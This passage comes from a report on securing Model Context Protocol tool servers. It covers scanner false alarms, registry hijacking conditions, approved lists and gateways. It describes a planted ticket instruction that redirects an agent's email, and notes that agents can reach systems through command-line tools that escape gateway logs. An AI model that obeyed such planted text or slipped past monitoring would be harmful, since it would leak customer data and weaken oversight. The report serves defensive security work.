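Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories are vulnerable, but they got this figure by mistakenly applying the share of sampled findings that were real, 4.1%, to repositories. Applying that share to the roughly 15,000 findings they sampled from gives about 610 real vulnerabilities, and one repository can contain several. Their full range of 600 to 1,650 is a better guide than the single figure because it allows for flaws that the second agent wrongly discarded.

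Securin, a security company, claims that 70% of the servers it scanned, 1,770 repositories, have exploitable command-injection flaws. That is almost 400 times Kraishan's corrected share and 66 times the uncorrected one. Oliveira and Fiser's range covers every type of exploitable flaw, yet its upper end is only 8.6% of repositories. Securin's 70% is more plausible as the share of servers with code that deserves a closer look than as the share that an attacker could take over.

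### False alarms and automatic blocking

Malicious servers are probably much rarer than faulty ones, which makes them harder to detect automatically. Suppose a catalogue has 15,000 servers, three of them malicious, and a scanner catches all three but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The scanner would raise about 150 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Automatically removing every flagged server would take down about 50 harmless servers for each malicious one.

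A scanner with excellent test results can still do worse than this. Xing and colleagues tested MCP-Guard by drawing on samples of which about 41% were malicious. With GPT-4o-mini as its final stage, it caught 99.5% of the attacks, and 91.5% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6.4% of harmless samples. At that rate, it would raise about 960 false alarms in the hypothetical catalogue, and roughly three alarms in a thousand would be correct. The number of false alarms could be higher, because most servers have several tool descriptions and each could trigger one.

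The same 1% error rate is much easier to manage inside one company. If employees ask for 200 new servers a year, the scanner would raise about two false alarms, and someone could review both. The company could hold a flagged server until that review instead of banning it permanently. It could still automatically block packages that match an entry in a database of known malware, such as OSV's entry for postmark-mcp, because a match doesn't depend on a guess about the code.

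Some findings about accidental faults also suit automatic rules better than others. Kraishan suggests a development team could let the scanner stop a release when it finds a dependency that is not pinned to a specific version, since 93% of those findings were correct and the fix is usually simple. For command injection, Kraishan recommends data-flow analysis before anyone spends time on the alert.

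A clean scan is only weak evidence that a server is safe. If the hypothetical scanner caught two of the three malicious servers, the chance that a server with a clean result was malicious would fall from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 14,850. Most of the reassurance would come from how rare malicious servers are in the catalogue. That average is a poor guide to the risk from a server written for a single target, whose author may have tested it against the same scanners.

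### Stars, maintenance and licences

Without a scanner, an employee may judge a server by its popularity, how recently it was updated and whether it has a licence. In Kraishan's tests, these signals were poor predictors of high-severity findings.

About half of the scanned servers had no stars, so star counts don't help anyone choose among them. When Kraishan divided the servers into ten groups by popularity, the share with a high-severity finding was highest in the second-least popular group, at 18.6%, and lowest in the most popular group, at 7.5%. The share rose and fell across the groups in between, with no steady trend.

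Stars looked more useful once Kraishan adjusted for code size and age. The odds of a high-severity finding were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for an otherwise identical server with none. But popular servers tend to have more code, and servers with more code had more findings, which cancels out much of the advantage. Recent maintenance and a declared licence had no reliable effect. Archived projects, which their owners have marked as inactive, had about 1.5 times the odds of a finding.

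These results use the scanner's uncorrected findings, many of which were false alarms. False alarms can hide a real relationship, and the scanner has more chances to raise them in a large project. The analysis also covers only accidental faults, so it can't show whether popularity protects against malice. The MIOU attackers faked their stars, which is a good reason to doubt that it does.

Maintenance and licences can still matter for other reasons. An active developer is more likely to fix a fault that the company reports in the email server. If no developer fixes it, a suitable licence lets the company repair and maintain its own copy.

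## Registries, approved lists and gateways

A scan checks one server at one point in time. To keep the next unreviewed server off the support engineer's laptop, the company has to control where clients get their servers, which ones they run and which calls go through. Public registries provide little of this control, so the company must provide most of it itself.

### From publication to removal in the official registry

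The official MCP registry has the backing of Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, a directory of tool servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry stores no code, only entries that point to packages on sites such as npm or to remote servers. The service is still in preview more than a year after its first entries appeared, and its maintainers warn that they may reset the data. The April 2026 charter of the Model Context Protocol group that runs the registry gives no date for a final version of the registry's programming interface.

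A developer has to prove control of a name before publishing under it. Under the Model Context Protocol publishing rules, someone who signs in to GitHub as "alice" can use names that begin with "io.github.alice". A company that owns example.com can use names that begin with "com.example" after placing a cryptographic key in the domain's public records or on its website. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can now publish under the organisation's name, which stops ordinary members from overwriting its entries.

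If users download the server, the registry also checks the package. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires most packages to contain the server's registry name, for example in a settings file on npm or in the introductory text on PyPI. Only someone who can publish the package can add that name, so a stranger can't claim another developer's package. For ready-made bundles hosted on GitHub or GitLab, the registry entry instead contains a fingerprint of the file. The registry doesn't check this fingerprint and relies on clients to do so before installation.

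Remote servers get less scrutiny. According to Model Context Protocol's *Remote Servers*, the registry doesn't verify that a publisher controls the web address in the entry. Two publishers can list the same address under different names, so a shared address doesn't mean that one endorses the other.

These requirements establish who published a server, but not whether that person is honest. The developer of postmark-mcp could have met them all with an ordinary GitHub account, because the npm package really was the developer's own. The entry's name would have started with that account's name instead of Postmark's domain, which a careful employee might have noticed.

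The registry leaves security scanning to the package repositories and other catalogues that copy its entries. Socket quotes Tadas Antanavicius, one of the project's leaders, as saying early on that the team was "deferring" code scanning and countermeasures against tool poisoning. The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal material and servers that don't work, but Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* allows servers with security vulnerabilities and advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

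Clients aren't supposed to read the official registry directly. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* says that marketplaces and other catalogues copy its entries, perhaps once an hour, and can add user ratings or scan results before clients see them. Two employees who install the same server through different clients may therefore get very different amounts of checking.

Developers can't edit a registry entry after publishing it. The Model Context Protocol versioning rules require a new version for every change, which preserves a history of the entry, but not of the tool descriptions that the server sends to the model. The registry usually marks the highest version number as the latest, but it always does so for a new version whose label doesn't follow the standard numbering format. A developer who publishes an old build under an informal label could therefore accidentally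 make it the recommended version.

Developers can't withdraw their entries either, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. When the maintainers remove a malicious server, they mark its entry "deleted" but leave it readable. They recommend that other catalogues keep this status up to date, but each catalogue decides whether to drop the server. Copies already on laptops keep running, as with postmark-mcp. Anyone who discovers a malicious server should also report it to the package repository, because new users download the code there.

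After an employee removes a server from a client, old conversations can still mention its tools. In tests by Li and Gao, all four clients sometimes tried to call tools that no longer existed because the model had found them in the conversation history. The calls failed, but the model could then pick the wrong tool.

### Hijacking conditions in six registries

Other public catalogues had weaker links between a listing and its developer. In mid-2025, Li and Gao examined npm, the server registry Smithery and four catalogues that link to code elsewhere. More than 99% of the servers in those four catalogues were on GitHub, so a listing was only as reliable as the GitHub account behind it. The researchers looked for conditions that would let a stranger take over a listed server or pass off another one as the original:

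| Condition | Number found | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The listing points to a deleted GitHub account | 212 cases in which the account name was free | A stranger registers the name and publishes a different server |
| The developer has renamed the account, but the listing uses the old name | 304 accounts | A stranger takes the old name, and the link stops leading to the real server |
| A setup example contains a working GitHub token | 5 tokens | Whoever finds the token changes the developer's code |
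| npm packages share a base name but have different prefixes or endings | 408 groups | A user installs the wrong package |

The first two conditions together affected about 1% of the 52,539 listings in the four catalogues, and the same server may appear in more than one catalogue. Li and Gao tested whether account names were available but didn't take over any servers or report that anyone else had. GitHub permanently retires the names of some popular repositories when their owners leave, so an available account name doesn't always allow a takeover.

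For 139 of the 304 renamed accounts, someone had listed the same server again under the new name. An employee searching the catalogue could see both entries and have no obvious reason to prefer the safe one.

The similar package names are weaker evidence of danger. In 80.6% of the 408 groups, the packages came from different developers, but two people can honestly write a server for the same product and choose nearly the same name. The leaked tokens were a clearer fault. The catalogue mcp.so had published them in its setup examples. It didn't reply when the researchers reported them, but a later check found only one token, which had expired.

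The official registry makes impersonation harder by requiring proof of ownership, but that proof depends on who controls an account or domain at the time. If a company lets its domain lapse, the next owner can prove control of it and may be able to publish under the same registry name.

### Where remote servers run

OX Security also checked where remote servers were hosted in its review of 15,465 entries, which Muncaster says came from the official registry, GitHub's registry and the marketplace for the coding tool Cline. Of the 5,095 distinct hostnames, 15.6% led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Another 0.45%, or about 23, used consumer tunnelling services, which give a personal computer a public web address. The OX researcher wrote in The Hacker News that these servers probably run in people's homes.

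OX is concerned about data residency, the requirement to keep certain data in certain countries. A company may restrict its cloud storage to one region while an employee's agent sends the same data to a server in another region. MCP has no standard way to express a geographic region, so a client can't enforce the company's rule by reading a protocol field.

A foreign address isn't a fault in itself. For a German company, the roughly 82% of hostnames that led to American machines may matter more than the 18 hostnames that led to machines in Russia. An address's location also doesn't show where the data ends up. Many websites use delivery networks that answer from a nearby machine and pass the request on, and OX notes that an operator can move a server after a check. A company with strict data residency rules would need a contract with the operator, and someone running a server at home is unlikely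 to offer one.

In its research on the MCP software kits, OX Security reports that nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious test server without review, while GitHub's managed registry blocked it. The summary doesn't include the result for the remaining marketplace. The article's claim that OX found "no guardrails and no review" in the marketplaces is therefore too broad. The test shows that a registry can block a malicious server, but not how often GitHub would catch a better disguised one.

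### Proposed repairs

Kraishan argues that registries should make changes visible, as older package repositories learned to do after repeated attacks. OX also calls for vetting, signed code and checks on where it came from. Each repair addresses a different failure:

| Repair | Failure it addresses | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The registry stores the tool definitions for every version | A developer rewrites a tool's description without changing its name | A remote server that sends clients different text from the text it registered |
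| The client asks for consent again when a server moves to another host | A takeover that looks like a routine move | A new owner of a lapsed domain, who keeps the same address |
| Developers sign releases and supply proof of origin | Someone alters a package or publishes from a stolen account | A dishonest developer who signs a malicious release |
| The client remembers what it first saw and compares it later | A changed host, package or description that the registry doesn't report | A server that was malicious from the start |

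Asking for consent again when a connector changes host wouldn't interrupt people often. Kraishan found that 441 of 37,160 updates (1.2%) changed the host. Rewritten descriptions were about 11 times as common, so a prompt for each one would add to approval fatigue. Kraishan proposes that registries publish machine-readable differences between versions. A client could then hold back only the changes that matter, such as a new instruction about where to send mail.

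A developer's signature ties a file to the holder of a particular key. Proof of origin, often called provenance, also shows which source code and build system produced the file. An attacker who steals a developer's npm password and publishes from another computer would normally lack that proof. Signing could also have stopped the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace if the editor had checked for Anthropic's signature before installing it. Signing does little for remote servers, because the user never receives the code.

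The last repair in the table doesn't require any registry to change. On first use, the client would save the server's host and a fingerprint of its package, and warn the employee if either changed. Kraishan recommends this as a stopgap. Saving the tool descriptions as well would catch a rewritten description, but a hostile operator could change only the code behind it.

### Approved lists, private registries and client settings

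Even without these reforms, a company can keep a list of approved servers and set its clients to block all others. A useful entry records the server's exact version, its owner inside the company, the permissions it may have and the date of its next review.

How the client recognises a server matters more than the length of the list. If the client checks only the name, an employee can give any program an approved name in the settings file, by accident or on purpose. Matching the full start command is safer because the command can include the package and its version. Matching a fingerprint of the installed code is safer still, but someone has to update the fingerprint with every release. For remote servers, the client can match only the web address.

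Three products illustrate the difference between what software enforces and what it leaves to the company. The details are from late 2025:

| Product | What the software enforces | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | A fixed set of servers, or a list that matches names, exact start commands or web addresses; a ban overrides an approval | Write precise entries and install the settings on every managed laptop |
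| GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant | A "registry only" mode, which at first checked just a server's name or identifier | Provide the registry and stop employees from editing configuration files to get around the check |
| Docker's MCP gateway | Each server runs in a container, a closed-off environment with limited memory and no access to the laptop's files unless the user grants it | Choose which folders to share and direct clients to the gateway |

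Claude Code allows every server if the approved list is undefined and blocks every server if the list is empty. An administrator who confuses the two could leave the company unprotected. Claude Code's settings don't apply to other AI clients on the same laptop, so the company also has to control which AI applications employees can install.

An approved list that doesn't block all other servers can leave approved tools open to interference. Li and Gao connected two servers to Cursor, each with a tool called "send_email". Cursor ran the one that came first in its configuration, regardless of which one the model chose. An unapproved server could therefore receive messages meant for an approved one. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classed it as a functional issue. Blocking all unapproved servers removes this risk, provided the approved servers don't share tool names.

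Administrator consoles may also give different counts of a company's connectors. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) describes a company whose Microsoft 365 settings showed 122 MCP connections while two security consoles showed five servers. The 122 were connectors available or turned on for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the five were servers that Microsoft's security software had detected. An administrator could mistake 122 for a count of risky servers, or five for a complete inventory.

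For a larger company, a private registry is a convenient way to distribute an approved list. Employees can browse it in their client and install a reviewed server in a few clicks, which is nearly as easy as using a public catalogue. The official registry doesn't accept servers that only one company can reach, and its maintainers advise companies to run their own registry for these. They don't support using their code for this, but they publish the interface that a private registry must implement for clients to read its list.

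A private registry that points to npm still depends on npm. The company gets more control if it also stores reviewed copies of the packages and their dependencies, so that an installation never fetches new code from outside. The company then has to bring in security fixes itself.

### One call through a gateway

An approved list controls whether the support engineer's assistant may use the ticket server at all, while a gateway can allow or block a particular search. The gateway sits between the client and the tool servers and appears to the client as one remote server with many tools.

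Suppose the company has replaced the engineer's two connectors with reviewed ones behind a gateway. The engineer signs in with a company account and again asks the assistant to update every customer waiting for news about the outage. When the client requests the list of tools, the gateway returns only those that the support team may use, such as searching tickets and sending email, and leaves out a tool for deleting tickets. It also compares each tool's description with the text the company approved. If the ticket server has changed a description, the gateway can withhold that tool until someone has reviewed the change.

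The model then sends a call to search open tickets for "outage". The gateway checks the engineer's identity, the tool and the inputs, and may limit how many tickets one search can return. If the call passes, the gateway attaches a separate credential for the ticket server. The laptop never holds that credential, so malware on the laptop can't copy it from a settings file.

The tickets come back through the gateway, which can remove card numbers or look for planted instructions before the model reads the text. The gateway also records who called which tool and when. Logging the full contents would help an investigation more, but it would also create another store of customers' data, so the company has to decide what to keep and for how long.

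Suppose one ticket contains a planted instruction that makes the model send its update to an outside address. The gateway can compare the recipient with the customer addresses in the tickets and hold the message if it doesn't match. To do this, it must link the email to the earlier search. A gateway that checks each call separately would find only a permitted tool, a valid user and a normal email address.

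Even the better rule would miss some attacks. If the instruction was to have the assistant copy a private message into its reply to the same customer, the recipient would be correct. The gateway would have to determine whether the text belonged in the reply, and language models and scanners still get such decisions wrong. The rule would also have missed the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp, which the company could have caught only by inspecting the server's own outgoing mail.

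A gateway is also an attractive target, because it may hold credentials for every system behind it. Short-lived credentials and separate permissions for each team limit what an intruder gains. If the gateway fails, agents may lose access to all their tools, so the company needs to decide in advance whether anyone may connect directly during an outage.

### Ways around the controls

Traffic reaches a gateway only if the client sends it there, so calls to local servers and to connectors run from a vendor's cloud can bypass it. Blocking known addresses on the office network catches some of this traffic, but enforcing the rule at the data source is better. If the ticket database accepts agents only with credentials that the gateway holds, an employee's agent that bypasses the gateway cannot log in. Blocking unreviewed OAuth grants protects the mailbox in the same way.

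Agents can also reach company systems without MCP. Many coding agents can run commands, and developers' laptops often have command-line programs that are already signed in to a code host or cloud account. An agent that runs one of these programs can read the same repositories as a tool server would, with no MCP call for the gateway to record. A skill package may contain instructions to do this. An approved list of tool servers doesn't cover command-line programs or skill packages.

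A gateway offers developers who use coding agents less protection than it offers the support engineer, whose desktop assistant may have no way to run commands. But a company can also restrict which commands a coding agent runs, place the agent in a container without the developer's saved logins, and give it a narrow credential of its own. These limits apply whether the agent uses a tool server, a command or a skill. The gateway still records the calls that pass through it, though an investigator shouldn't treat a quiet log as proof that the agent did nothing.

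Slow approval is a more ordinary problem. Suppose employees request 200 servers a year and one reviewer can assess three a week for 46 weeks, or 138 a year. At the end of the first year, 62 requests are waiting, and the newest won't be assessed for about 21 weeks. Few employees will wait that long for something they can install in two minutes, and the Dutch study of shadow IT suggests that many won't ask at all.

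The company can shorten the queue without making every review less thorough. If half of the requests are for servers already approved for another team, or for read-only servers from an existing supplier, it could approve these almost immediately, and the reviewer could handle the other 100 with time to spare. Temporary approval with test data would also let an employee find out whether a server is useful before anyone spends hours reviewing its code. Some of these quick decisions will be wrong, so they suit a server that searches public documentation better than one that can send mail.

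### Official guidance

The main official document on MCP security is the US National Security Agency's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), announced on 20 May (NSA, 2026). It describes gaps that developers and users need to close before relying on MCP in security-critical settings. It treats authentication, authorization and input checks as necessary but warns that established defences don't adequately cover the new risks of agents.

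Many of the weaknesses come from how companies and developers use MCP. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists weak access controls, poor approval workflows and limited audit logs among the NSA's concerns. The article also notes that, according to the MCP specification, the protocol can't enforce consent or privacy.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a top ten for MCP. According to the summary in mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026*, the list includes missing records of tool calls and "shadow MCP servers", which run outside formal security control. The summary suggests finding these servers through laptop inventories and network logs, then requiring installation through one central point. That would control which servers employees install, but the company would still need a gateway or another log to see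 what agents do with them.

Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that the standards agency NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA have also published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents involving rogue AI agents. To prepare, a company that uses connectors would sensibly keep a record of their credentials and owners, which an approved list can hold.

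### Evidence that the controls work

There is little direct evidence that these controls reduce breaches. Kraishan, Li and Gao, and OX measured conditions that could lead to an attack, but didn't compare companies that use an approved list or a gateway with companies that don't. Such a comparison would be difficult because a company that runs a gateway probably has better security in other ways.

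Known incidents offer a rougher test. For each one, the published account is detailed enough to estimate whether a control would have interrupted the attack:

| Incident | Approved list of tool servers | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Yes, if it fixed the version at 1.0.15 or earlier; no, if it checked only the name | No; the server added the hidden recipient after the call |
| MIOU's fake servers | Yes, on any client that enforced it | Only if the client could start no other servers |
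| Context.ai and Vercel | No; the employee granted access through Google | No; the access didn't go through a tool server |
| Mittwald | No; the server was genuine | No; the theft happened on Mittwald's server |
| Altered Claude Code extension | No; it was an editor extension | No; its code ran directly on the laptop |

A strict approved list would probably have helped in two of the five cases, and a gateway in one at most. These are well-documented incidents, not a random sample, so the proportions don't predict how many future attacks either control would stop. They are also a hard test for gateways, because gateways are most useful when someone misleads an agent into making a harmful call, and none of these five breaches began that way.
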